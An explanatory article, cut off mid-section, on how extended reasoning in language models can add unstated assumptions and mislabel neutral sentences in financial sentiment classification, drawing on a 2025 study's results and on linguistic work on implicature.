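# Overthinking in reasoning models: how extended reasoning adds unstated assumptions and mislabels plain statements

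## Reasoning models and the task of labelling a sentence

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Companies offer such models mainly for mathematics, programming and other work with many steps, but people also use them for smaller tasks such as classification, in which the model assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Overthinking is reasoning beyond what the task needs. In classification, an overthinking model can add an assumption to its reasoning that the text neither states nor entails, then label the text as if it contained that assumption. The best-documented case comes from *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), a study of financial sentiment in which a model interpreted a description of where a property company operates as news of growth.

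### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around the model picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the user's prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the generated tokens, each run computes P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token given the prompt and everything generated so far. An earlier token stays in the text even if later tokens contradict it.

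In direct labelling, the user asks for the label alone and the model writes no reasoning, so the label y depends only on the instructions and the sentence, together x. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to make these models more efficient, divides the output into this reasoning process c, made up of steps c₁ to cₜ, and a final answer y. The label then comes from P(y | x, c) instead of P(y | x). Because the model itself produced c, any guesses it makes in the trace become part of the input to the label, along with any sound deductions.

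Developers train models to behave this way, and the dominant method has two stages, according to Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. For DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that set the pattern for many others, Yue and colleagues describe simple rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format. These rewards do not depend on whether each line of the trace follows from the question.

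Extra reasoning normally helps because each written step becomes input to the next, so the model can build on intermediate results instead of answering in one go. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the gains come from this longer context and not from deeper computation on each token. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, point to improvements in mathematics, code generation and reasoning about images. When Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, ran the open model Qwen3-235B on a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 74.75% with reasoning off to 91.50% with it on. Labelling a one-line sentence about a company involves far fewer intermediate results than these tasks do.

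### Requested reasoning, built-in reasoning and the settings that control it

Before reasoning models existed, users could get a language model to write out its reasoning through chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt tells the model to reason step by step before it answers. Without that instruction, an ordinary model asked for a label will usually return just the label. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace without being asked because it was trained to, and an instruction in the prompt may not stop it. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models kept reasoning despite instructions to answer directly. A user who wants direct labelling from a reasoning model therefore generally needs a setting outside the prompt, and providers have offered three kinds.

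The simplest control is an on/off switch for reasoning. The Qwen3 models have one, so Zhang and colleagues could run the same model with reasoning on and off and compare the results. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason would mix the effect of reasoning with the effects of every other difference between the two.

A token budget specifies an amount of reasoning in tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, gives a minimum budget of 1,024 tokens and describes the budget as a target, so the model may stop well short of it. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a budget of 0 turns reasoning off and a budget of −1 lets the amount vary with the complexity of the request. Anthropic and Google have both deprecated token budgets, according to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the software the UK's AI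 Security Institute uses to test models.

Their replacement is the effort level, a named step on a scale. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", and each of its models accepts only part of it. The effort level influences the length of the trace but doesn't determine it. UK AISI notes that a GPT-5.6 model may produce no reasoning tokens on prompts it treats as easy, even at a high setting. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* similarly reports that "low", the bottom of the Claude scale, skips reasoning on simple tasks. An experimenter who compares "low" with "high" therefore has to count the tokens to find out whether the traces differed in length.

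Two of the providers advise that labelling needs little or no reasoning. OpenAI lists classification among the common uses of the "none" setting, though the reason it gives is speed. Google lists classification among the easy tasks for which reasoning could be off, such as deciding whether an email asks for a meeting or just provides information. Several recent models let users reduce reasoning but not turn it off. GPT-6 Astra rejects a request for "none", Gemini 3.1 Pro has no way to disable reasoning, and Anthropic keeps it always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Most people will not change the setting anyway, and "medium" and "high" are by far the most common defaults in the list that UK AISI maintains.

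Users cannot always read a model's full reasoning. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens and bills for them as output. Google returns only summaries of the trace, and Anthropic states that the text it displays is never the raw chain of thought. Finding the line where a model added an assumption is easier with an open model such as Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1, which users can run themselves and whose traces they can read in full.

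### Positive, negative and neutral

Sentiment labelling sorts text by whether it carries good news, bad news or neither. In finance the text is often a single sentence from a news story or a company report. Here are three invented sentences about an invented company, one for each label:

- Positive: "Brackwell Foods raised its profit forecast for the year by 12%."
- Negative: "Brackwell Foods lost its largest customer in March."
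- Neutral: "Brackwell Foods bakes bread and cakes at nine sites."

The first two sentences report a change in a particular direction, while the third only describes the business. Labelling the third neutral means judging that it reports no such change, but a reader who looks for one can easily infer it through plausible steps that the sentence doesn't state. The reader might reason that having nine sites suggests a company of some size, that companies usually reach that size only by doing well, and that the sentence is therefore good news. A more pessimistic reader might reason that nine bakeries are expensive to run.

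The other two labels are harder to change in this way. If a reader sees the raised forecast and assumes that investors will be pleased, the label is still "positive". The reader could argue for a different label, perhaps by assuming that the market had hoped for 15%, but the argument would have to outweigh a fact in the sentence. The neutral sentence contains no such fact, so a single favourable or unfavourable assumption is enough to change its label.

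### Scoring the labels

Accuracy, the share of sentences that receive the right label, is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If a test set has six neutral sentences, two positive and two negative, a program that labels every sentence "neutral" regardless of its content scores 60%.

Researchers therefore often score each label separately. Precision asks: of the sentences to which the model gave this label, what share really carry it? Recall asks the reverse: of the sentences that really carry this label, to what share did the model give it? F1 combines the two in one number that is high only when both are high:

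F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels, with each label counting equally however many sentences it has. It ranges from 0 to 1.

In this example, a model labels the same ten sentences. It labels both positive and both negative sentences correctly, but it reads too much into three of the six neutral ones and labels them positive.

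| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 of 5 = 0.40 | 2 of 2 = 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Negative | 2 of 2 = 1.00 | 2 of 2 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 3 of 3 = 1.00 | 3 of 6 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

The macro-F1 is (0.57 + 1.00 + 0.67) ÷ 3, or about 0.75, and the accuracy is 70%. The program that always answers "neutral" gets an F1 of 0.75 on that label and 0 on the other two, so its macro-F1 is only 0.25.

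Each over-read sentence lowers both the recall of "neutral" and the precision of "positive". The single figure of 0.75 does not show this pattern, because a model with quite different faults could reach the same score. A claim about over-reading therefore needs the counts for each label or, better still, the sentences themselves.

### Two meanings of "overthinking"

The older and more common concern is waste. Yue and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a full chain of reasoning to answer "What is 2 + 3?". Zhang and colleagues similarly begin by defining overthinking as generating extra reasoning tokens that don't improve performance. They measure it as the increase in output length when reasoning is turned on, counting only questions that the same model already answers correctly with reasoning off.

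By that measure, overthinking is widespread. Across the 14 models in the study, reasoning took five to twenty times as long on simple queries, with little or no improvement. On the easiest grade of school word problems, Qwen3-235B scored 97.44% without reasoning and 100% with it, while the average output grew from 46.5 words to 320. Reasoning added almost 17 points on the harder set, but Zhang and colleagues judge that about 80% of the extra computation there had no measurable benefit. Reasoning also helped negligibly on tasks that leave little to work out, such as recognising that a question has no answer. Those tasks are probably the closest in the study to labelling a plain sentence.

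A trace that wastes time and money can still end on the right label. In its second sense, overthinking makes the answer worse. Caldarella and colleagues argue that earlier work treated overthinking largely as a matter of efficiency. They distinguish "verbose" overthinking, which leaves a correct answer intact, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches a correct answer but ends on a wrong one. In their experiments, mostly with models that reason about images, methods that stop the reasoning early cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce the harmful kind. Hu and colleagues find a recurring pattern across several studies in which accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then peaks and declines.

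Average scores can hide this sort of harm. If reasoning corrects ten answers in a hundred and spoils four, the score rises by six points and doesn't show the four new errors. They would be easier to notice in per-label scores if all four were on neutral sentences. A long trace that ends in a wrong label is also weak evidence that reasoning caused the error, since the same model might have given the same label without reasoning.

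## The documented case: a company description read as a sign of growth

In June 2025, Dimitris Vamvourellis and Dhagash Mehta of the asset manager BlackRock published *Reasoning or Overthinking*, which tested whether reasoning brings a language model's sentiment labels closer to the labels that people give. They found that it does not, and the best combination they tried was an ordinary model asked for the label alone. The paper reports scores over thousands of sentences and prints a handful of answers in full. The description of the property company is one of five sample sentences in its appendix.

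### The experiment

The sentences come from the Financial PhraseBank, a widely used test set of 4,845 English sentences from financial news. Between five and eight people with knowledge of finance read each sentence, and the majority decided its label. The labels are 59.4% neutral, 28.1% positive and 12.4% negative. All annotators agreed on 2,262 sentences, while only 50–65% agreed on another 627.

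Vamvourellis and Mehta tested three OpenAI models without showing them any labelled examples. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are ordinary language models, and o3-mini is a small reasoning model. Each model labelled the sentences under four prompts:

- Direct labelling: give the answer alone.
- Short reasoning: think step by step for a "short" amount of time, then answer.
- Long reasoning: the same instruction with "long" in place of "short".
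- Label-first prompting: answer, then explain in one or two sentences.

These prompts asked for sentiment indirectly. They told the model to pretend to be a financial expert with experience of recommending stocks, presented the sentence as a headline, and asked whether it was good or bad for the company's stock price in the short term. The model could answer "YES" for good news, "NO" for bad news or "UNKNOWN" if uncertain, which correspond to positive, negative and neutral. This wording fits plain descriptions poorly. Headlines normally report news, so calling a description a headline suggests that it contains some. The only neutral answer is also "UNKNOWN", which is meant for uncertainty, even when the sentence clearly contains no news.

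o3-mini reasoned even when given the direct prompt. On the sentence about the property company, GPT-4.1 answered that prompt in 7 tokens and GPT-4o in 10, while o3-mini used 529, nearly all of them hidden, to return a single word. The experiment therefore compares answers with and without reasoning for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but not for o3-mini.

Two much smaller models provided a benchmark. Both are versions of FinBERT, an older type of language model, fine-tuned to output only a financial sentiment label. FinBERT-Prosus was trained on 3,101 sentences from the PhraseBank, so its training data overlapped with much of the test. FinBERT-Tone was trained on 10,000 sentences from analysts' reports, without that overlap.

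### Reasoning lowered the scores, mostly on the clearest sentences

The table gives macro-F1 at the two extremes of agreement between the annotators.

| Model | Prompt | Unanimous sentences | 50–65% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 0.895 | 0.561 |
| GPT-4o | Short reasoning | 0.841 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4o | Long reasoning | 0.866 | 0.505 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 0.890 | 0.552 |
| GPT-4.1 | Short reasoning | 0.776 | 0.504 |
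| GPT-4.1 | Long reasoning | 0.799 | 0.534 |
| o3-mini | Direct | 0.797 | 0.504 |
| o3-mini | Short reasoning | 0.776 | 0.482 |
| o3-mini | Long reasoning | 0.784 | 0.506 |

On sentences the annotators labeled unanimously, GPT-4.1 dropped from 0.890 to 0.799, level with o3-mini, when the prompt asked for long reasoning. GPT-4o dropped much less. o3-mini did best with label-first prompting, but its score of 0.825 was still well below those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o under the direct prompt. FinBERT-Tone, a much smaller model, scored 0.897, but only 0.436 on the sentences the annotators disagreed about most.

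The gap between direct labelling and reasoning generally shrinks as the sentences become more ambiguous. For GPT-4.1 with long reasoning, it narrows from 0.091 to 0.018. For GPT-4o with long reasoning, however, it widens from 0.029 to 0.056. Both ordinary models did best under the direct prompt at every level of agreement, so the scores don't support Vamvourellis and Mehta's suggestion that reasoning might modestly help in ambiguous cases. Reasoning didn't help with difficult wording either. On the quarter of sentences that were hardest to read, by a formula based on word and sentence length, GPT-4.1 scored 0.727 with the direct prompt and 0.640 with long reasoning.

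Oddly, reasoning lowered scores most on sentences where every annotator gave the same answer. A tendency to find something extra in clear sentences would explain this better than mistakes in untangling difficult ones, which should have caused the largest losses on the difficult sentences. Average scores can't show whether the models did find something extra, so the printed answers are more informative.

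### Pacific Office Properties Trust

The sentence is about a company based in Los Angeles called Pacific Office Properties Trust. It states that the company "acquires, owns, and operates" office properties and names Honolulu, San Diego, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its label in the PhraseBank is neutral. Both versions of FinBERT agreed with that label, and the three OpenAI models answered as follows:

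| Model | Direct | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral | Neutral | Positive | Neutral |
| GPT-4.1 | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| o3-mini | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Under the direct prompt, o3-mini returned only the label, but its other three answers included an explanation. With short reasoning, it wrote that the company was "actively expanding its portfolio". With long reasoning, it treated the sentence as an announcement that the company was buying properties in important markets, and added that investors often welcome news of acquisitions. When it gave the label first and then explained it, it also inferred growth from the acquisition of offices. In all three explanations, o3-mini treated a description of the company's usual business as news of something the company had just done.

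GPT-4.1 reasoned at length and reached the opposite conclusion. It described the sentence as a general account of the company's business model and locations, with no new development that would move the stock price. A request for long reasoning was therefore not enough on its own to produce the error.

GPT-4o's answers are the most revealing. With long reasoning, it wrote that the company was expanding, that expansion could increase revenue, and that investors tend to see this as a sign of growth, and it answered positive. With short reasoning, it made the same claim about expansion in almost the same words, but then noted that there were no details of the terms or financial impact of the acquisitions, and answered neutral. The model added the assumption both times, but only the positive label was wrong, so a count of wrong labels would miss the assumption in the short-reasoning answer.

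Vamvourellis and Mehta describe o3-mini as inferring growth in this example from the company's "mere presence in a few U.S. towns". That description is unfair to the model. The sentence places the company in four cities, but its first verb is "acquires", and a company that acquires offices may well be growing. All of o3-mini's explanations start from the acquisitions, and none relies on the idea that having offices in Phoenix is good news in itself.

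Even so, "acquires" doesn't mean the company is growing. The present tense describes what the company regularly does, as "bakes bread" describes what a bakery does. A property company can sell as many offices as it buys each year, and the sentence mentions no particular purchase. The model did go beyond the text, but its inference was smaller and more natural than the phrase "mere presence" suggests.

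An inference that goes beyond the text can also produce the right label. Another of the five examples reports a third-quarter loss that was €0.3 million smaller than the second-quarter loss. Both versions of FinBERT labelled it negative, probably because of the word "loss". All three OpenAI models labelled it positive under every prompt, as the annotators had. That label depends on inferring that a smaller loss is an improvement, which the sentence does not state. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the positive label under the direct prompt without writing any reasoning.

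### How often neutral sentences became positive

One sentence could be a fluke. To see whether o3-mini often made this kind of error, Vamvourellis and Mehta published confusion matrices, which are grids showing how often a model gave each answer to sentences with each true label. This is the matrix for o3-mini under the direct prompt:

| True label | Answered positive | Answered negative | Answered neutral | Total |
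|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
| Negative | 0.4 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| Neutral | 25.3 | 5.1 | 28.9 | 59.3 |

These figures are percentages of all the sentences in the test. The 25.3 in the bottom row is the percentage of all sentences that were neutral but that o3-mini labelled positive. Neutral sentences make up 59.3% of the total, so o3-mini mislabelled 25.3 ÷ 59.3, or about 43%, of them as positive. The paper's discussion can mislead readers on this point, because it gives o3-mini's rate of calling neutral sentences positive as 22–26%.

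The next table converts the six matrices in the main text in this way. The last column shows how many of the truly positive sentences each model labeled positive.

| Model and prompt | Neutral called positive | Neutral called negative | Neutral called neutral | Positive called positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 20% | 8% | 72% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 22% | 10% | 68% | 80% |
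| GPT-4.1, direct | 24% | 7% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, short reasoning | 36% | 13% | 51% | 90% |
| o3-mini, direct | 43% | 9% | 49% | 95% |
| o3-mini, short reasoning | 44% | 10% | 46% | 95% |

Under the direct prompt, o3-mini called about 1,230 neutral sentences positive, compared with about 570 for GPT-4o. Confusing neutral with positive was the most common error for every model in the table, and the human annotators also disagreed most about that distinction. But o3-mini called sentences positive far more often than the other models did. It labelled 52.5% of all sentences positive, although only 28.2% carry that label, and barely half of its positive labels were correct.

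Asking for short reasoning hardly changed how GPT-4o labeled neutral sentences, but it changed GPT-4.1's labels a great deal. GPT-4.1 labeled many more neutral sentences positive, and the share it labeled negative nearly doubled, from 7% to 13%. Reasoning therefore seems to have both biased GPT-4.1 toward positive labels and made it less likely to label a sentence neutral.

These proportions don't measure how often the models over-read. A matrix records only the label, not the reason for it. A model that answered "positive" may have invented an expansion, reacted to a cheerful word, or reasonably disagreed with the annotators. The matrices also cover the whole dataset, including the sentences that divided the annotators. o3-mini found 95% of the truly positive sentences, while GPT-4o found 80%. A model that is more inclined to answer "positive" would find more of the positive sentences and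 also mislabel more of the others as positive, even if it didn't reason badly about particular companies.

Vamvourellis and Mehta mention the training data and the design of the model as possible causes of the lean. They also speculate that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.1 partly on reasoning written by models like o3-mini, which could explain why GPT-4.1 behaved like o3-mini when prompted to reason. They didn't test any of these ideas.

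The paper's appendix contains further matrices for long reasoning and label-first prompting, but they are not reliable. The matrix for GPT-4.1 with long reasoning is identical to the main-text matrix for GPT-4.1 with direct labelling. Its macro-F1 of 0.77 matches the published overall score for direct labelling, so the long-reasoning caption is almost certainly wrong. The appendix matrices for o3-mini also conflict with the paper's discussion. In them, the model labels neutral sentences positive in 16.0% and 17.7% of all cases, while the discussion gives 22–26% for every prompt. The main-text matrices are more reliable because their macro-F1 scores closely match the published ones.

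### Evidence from newer models

OpenAI has since replaced all three models with later generations, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on models from 2026. The closest test on the same data is in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 draft by Bisharat and Hean. They gave the unanimous PhraseBank sentences to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.933. Its F1 on the neutral sentences was 0.946, so it can't have mislabeled many of them as positive.

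Bisharat and Hean did not compare answers with and without reasoning, and they used a simpler prompt that asked for positive, neutral or negative. With that prompt, a version of the open model Qwen 2.5 small enough to run on a laptop scored 0.907, higher than any OpenAI model in the 2025 experiment. Qwen 2.5 is unlikely to be better than GPT-4o at interpreting financial news, so some of the over-reading in 2025 may have come from asking about stock prices.

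*FinSentLLM* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for newer models. On the unanimous sentences, GPT-5 scored 0.930 and the older, cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 0.945. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o mini is not, but they differ in many other ways, and the paper doesn't give GPT-5's reasoning setting.

*Does Explicit Reasoning Help in Finance?*, a study of open and commercial models, found that reasoning gave little or no gain over direct answers in classifying financial sentiment or headlines. Outside finance, *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) tested 504 combinations of model and setting. Reasoning lowered F1 by up to 19.9 points when models chose between two sentiments, but raised it by up to 16 points when they chose among 27 emotions.

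The most recent models seem less sensitive to the amount of reasoning, at least on average. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well models label which meaning of a word a sentence uses. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at the highest setting, and Grok 4.3's fell from 93.1% to 92.9%. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), GPT-5 classified texts slightly worse with ordinary step-by-step reasoning than without it (0.871 against 0.873), but did better with long reasoning (0.890). These differences are much smaller than the drop for GPT-4.1 in 2025. None of these tests counted added assumptions, so a stable average could still hide some.

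Direct answers aren't always better for financial sentiment analysis either. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Target-Based Financial Sentiment Analysis*, Muhammad, Rospocher and colleagues gave models whole Bloomberg articles, many of which discuss more than one company, and asked for the sentiment towards each company. Without examples, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1 scored 0.81 and 0.80 in macro-F1, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.77. A model has a lot to work out in a long article with conflicting news about several companies.

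Structured analysis can raise scores even on the PhraseBank. In *An Evaluation of Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Du, Xing and colleagues had PaLM-2, an older Google model, analyze each sentence in steps, looking at features such as numbers, timing and comparisons. Macro-F1 on the unanimous sentences rose from 0.62 to 0.85. But the prompt also contained labelling rules, including one that figures without context could count as neutral, so the rules may have contributed as much to the gain as the reasoning did.

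### Four claims in one diagnosis

Vamvourellis and Mehta explain o3-mini's answer in a single sentence. In their account, extended reasoning led the model to extrapolate beyond the text instead of anchoring its prediction to it, and so to misclassify a neutral statement on the basis of assumptions it had generated. That explanation combines four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

1. The model added an assumption. The three printed explanations support this directly, since they describe an expansion that the sentence doesn't report. They are part of the final answers, though, and OpenAI keeps the reasoning that came before them hidden.
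2. The resulting label was wrong. It differs from the PhraseBank label, but whether that makes it an error depends on the standard that the annotators applied. Of some answers about small rises in sales, Vamvourellis and Mehta themselves say that reasoning which departs from the label is not necessarily incorrect.
3. Longer reasoning caused the error. GPT-4o's change from neutral to positive under the long-reasoning prompt fits this claim, and GPT-4.1's four neutral answers do not. For o3-mini there is no answer without reasoning to compare.
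4. The model held to its own inference over the text. The explanations are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if o3-mini had leaned towards "positive" from the start and then written a justification to match.

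## What a sentence says and what a reader adds

All three of o3-mini's explanations describe an expansion that the sentence about Pacific Office Properties Trust doesn't report, so the model seems to have added an assumption. But readers add things to sentences all the time, and often the addition is what the writer meant, so whether it is a mistake depends on how it relates to the text. Philosophers and linguists distinguish several such relations, which help show where the model's reading went wrong.

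### Stated, entailed, presupposed, implied or supplied

Another example sentence about the invented bakery is "Brackwell Foods stopped selling some of its cakes in March." A reader can get at least four kinds of information from it besides what it states.

A sentence entails whatever must be true if the sentence is true. The Brackwell Foods sentence entails that the company stopped selling at least one product in March. Stating an entailment adds no risk of error, even when it takes some work to find. In the appendix of *Reasoning or Overthinking*, one sample sentence reports that passenger traffic rose by 3.2% in January while seat capacity rose by 12.2%. The share of capacity that passengers filled must therefore have fallen by about 8%. Most of the models' explanations hedged this with "may" or "could", although it follows from the two figures by arithmetic. The explanations then added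 that emptier planes would hurt profits, which depends on knowledge of the airline business as well as the figures.

A sentence presupposes what a speaker must take for granted to use it properly. "Stopped" presupposes that Brackwell Foods sold these cakes before. A simple test is to turn the sentence into a question. Someone who asks "Did Brackwell Foods stop selling some of its cakes?" still takes the earlier sales for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives the example "Have you cheated again?", which someone who has never cheated can't answer with a simple yes or no.

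The bakery sentence also suggests that the company still sells its other cakes. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term "implicature" for what a speaker means without saying it. On his account, hearers assume that speakers are cooperating with them, and a cooperative writer who knew that the company had stopped selling all its cakes would have written "all". This inference is a scalar implicature because it goes from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. The writer can cancel it without contradiction by adding "In fact, it stopped selling all of them."

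Other implicatures depend on the conversation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going. If Alan had asked what she was doing that day, the same words would have meant something else.

Finally, a reader might conclude that the cakes were selling badly. That conclusion comes from the reader's knowledge of why companies drop products, and it could easily be wrong, since the price of an ingredient might have doubled. It differs from an implicature because the writer may not have meant it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who say "Some athletes smoke" normally mean that not all athletes do, and would not normally mean that some physically fit people will develop bladder cancer. A hearer who knows the risks of smoking could still draw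 the conclusion about cancer. The boundary between implicatures and readers' own conclusions is not sharp, because Alan also needs some knowledge of the world to understand Barb, if only that going to a party isn't work.

An unstated assumption is a premise that the model uses and that the text neither states nor entails. The fall in the share of seats filled is not an unstated assumption, because the sentence entails it without mentioning it. The sentence also entails the earlier cake sales, because a company can't stop selling something it never sold. "Not all the cakes" and "the cakes were selling badly" are both unstated assumptions, but a reader has much better grounds for "not all", which is probably what the writer meant. So an unstated assumption in a model's answer isn't enough to show that the model misread the text.

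### From "acquires" to pleased investors

The sentence about the property company states that it acquires, owns and operates offices in four cities and is based in Los Angeles. The sentence entails that the company owns property in Phoenix and presupposes that the company exists. It probably also implies that the company does most of its business in these four cities, since a writer describing it would otherwise have mentioned others. Nothing the sentence states or implies is good or bad news.

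o3-mini needed several further steps to reach "positive", and they are fairly explicit in its explanations. The table lists each step with a situation in which the step would be false but the original sentence would still be true.

| Step | The sentence would still be true if |
|---|---|
| The company is acquiring offices now | it had bought nothing for a year |
| The company is expanding | it was selling as many offices as it bought |
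| The company will earn more | the new offices stood half empty |
| Investors will be pleased | they thought the company had paid too much |

The text entails none of these steps, but some are easier to justify than others. The model had to make some forecast about earnings and investors because the prompt was about the stock price, and a sentence in a news story almost never entails a change in a share price. The annotators also had to guess how investors would react, because their instructions were about the stock price too.

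If the sentence had reported that the company had just bought an office building in Phoenix, a reader could reasonably infer that the company was expanding and that some investors would welcome this. The inference might be wrong, but it would be based on an event in the text.

The text does not support the step from "acquires" to "is acquiring". The simple present usually describes regular activity, and "acquires" fits that reading here because it is listed with "owns" and "operates", neither of which describes an event. Once a model has turned the description into a purchase, its remaining steps are ordinary guesses about business, which would sound sensible to anyone who did not recheck the sentence.

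GPT-4.1's answer with long reasoning contradicts this step. It lists acquisitions among things the sentence does not mention, even though the first verb is "acquires". That makes sense only if "acquires" describes the company's line of business. GPT-4o's neutral answer with short reasoning includes this step and leaves out only the effect on the stock price.

### The prompt called it a headline

Headlines are an exception to the rule about the simple present. At the top of a news page, "Brackwell Foods buys rival bakery" means that the company has just bought a rival or agreed to buy one, not that it routinely buys rival bakeries. The prompts called the "acquires" sentence a headline, which gave the models a reason to read the verb as an event, and o3-mini did treat the sentence as an announcement in its long-reasoning answer.

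The question had the same effect. It leads a cooperative reader to look for new information in the sentence, just as Alan looks for an answer in Barb's reply, and "acquires" is the only word that could provide any.

The word "headline" doesn't fully excuse the model's answer. A real headline about a purchase would name what the company had bought, and it probably wouldn't add that the company also owns and operates property. GPT-4.1 answered neutral to the same prompts, so a careful reader could avoid being misled by the word. The experiment can't show how much the word contributed, because it appeared in every prompt. Rerunning the prompts with "sentence" in place of "headline" would be an easy way to find out.

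The first claim in the diagnosis therefore holds in a narrower form. o3-mini did add the assumption that a purchase was under way, and the instructions made it easier to reach.

### Reasoning can also remove an inference

Vamvourellis and Mehta treat the example as an illustration of a more general pattern, in which extended reasoning leads a model to infer more than the text states. The pattern does not seem to hold for every kind of inference. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, a preprint from October, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning often makes models less likely to infer "not all" from "some".

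Research on human readers offers two competing predictions about how more thinking affects implicatures. On one theory, drawing an implicature takes effort, so more thinking should produce more implicatures. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals", presumably because all elephants are, take longer to respond than adults who accept it, and adults reject it less often under time pressure. Some researchers dispute this evidence. On the rival theory, a listener who hears "some" thinks "not all" by default, then drops it if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it. More thinking could then produce fewer implicatures.

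Kou and colleagues tested these predictions by changing only how much a model reasoned and keeping its weights, the numbers it learns in training, fixed. For Qwen3, they used the built-in reasoning switch to compare answers without reasoning to answers after the model reasoned until it stopped or reached 8,192 tokens. For GPT-5 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, they compared the lowest and highest effort levels. For open models that always reason, they inserted an empty reasoning trace so that the model had to answer immediately. This last comparison is less clean because those models were not trained to answer after an empty trace.

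In a typical item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to decide whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" is the pragmatic reading, which includes the implicature, and "no" is the literal one. Since both are legitimate readings of the sentence, the researchers recorded which one the model chose instead of marking it right or wrong. If R is the share of answers that take the pragmatic reading, the effect of reasoning is:

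ΔR = R with reasoning − R without reasoning

The table gives this change in percentage points for "some" (read as "not all") and "or" (read as "not both"). A negative value means the model became more literal. The last column gives the change in accuracy on a small set of indirect answers such as Barb's. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
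|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2* | −36.4* | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3* | −46.5* | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8* | −24.7* | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6* | −18.8* | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9* | +1.9 | +10.0* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9* | +4.4 | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2* | +10.6 | +2.5 |

Reasoning can almost eliminate the "not all" reading. On a larger set of 300 sentences containing "some", Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 38.8% of the time without reasoning and about 1% of the time with it. Kou and colleagues cut the reasoning traces short and found that many models favoured "not all" early on and rejected it later.

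Of 40 open reasoning models, 30 became more literal on "some", "or" or both. The other ten include four that moved towards the pragmatic reading and five that did not change significantly. The counting rule is slightly generous, since each model had two chances to qualify and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. The core sets were also small, with 26 to 33 sentences for each word. But the larger sets support the main result, since 47 of the 48 changes measured on them remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

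### Dropping an implicature without checking the context

A shift towards literal readings is sometimes an improvement. Kou and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on ImplicatureX, which tests whether models recognise implicatures and detect when a speaker cancels them. Without reasoning, the model read too much into the text on this test. It recognised every scalar implicature but detected only 46.4% of the cancellations. With reasoning, it recognised 65.2% of the implicatures and detected 94.2% of the cancellations.

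Both changes could come from one tendency to reject whatever the sentence doesn't strictly entail. A model with better judgement would keep the implicature where the context supports it and drop it elsewhere. The researchers tested for this with scenarios in which the speaker either had or hadn't checked every object before saying "some". A reader can safely infer "not all" from "some" only if the speaker has checked. A panel of human annotators judged 24 of the scenarios and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked every object and acceptable whenever the speaker hadn't.

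This difference had little effect on most models' answers. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's rate of pragmatic readings differed by only 4.2 points between the two kinds of scenario. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was much larger, at 84.0 points with low reasoning effort, but it shrank to 62.5 points with high effort. With more reasoning, that model's answers depended less on what the speaker knew, which should have decided them.

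If an engineer writes "some of the tests failed", a colleague will assume that others passed. Kou and colleagues warn that an assistant with reasoning turned on is more likely to treat the sentence as leaving open whether all of them failed. An assistant that reads the sentence this way adds nothing to it, but misses the engineer's implication that some tests passed.

### The exceptions depend partly on the question

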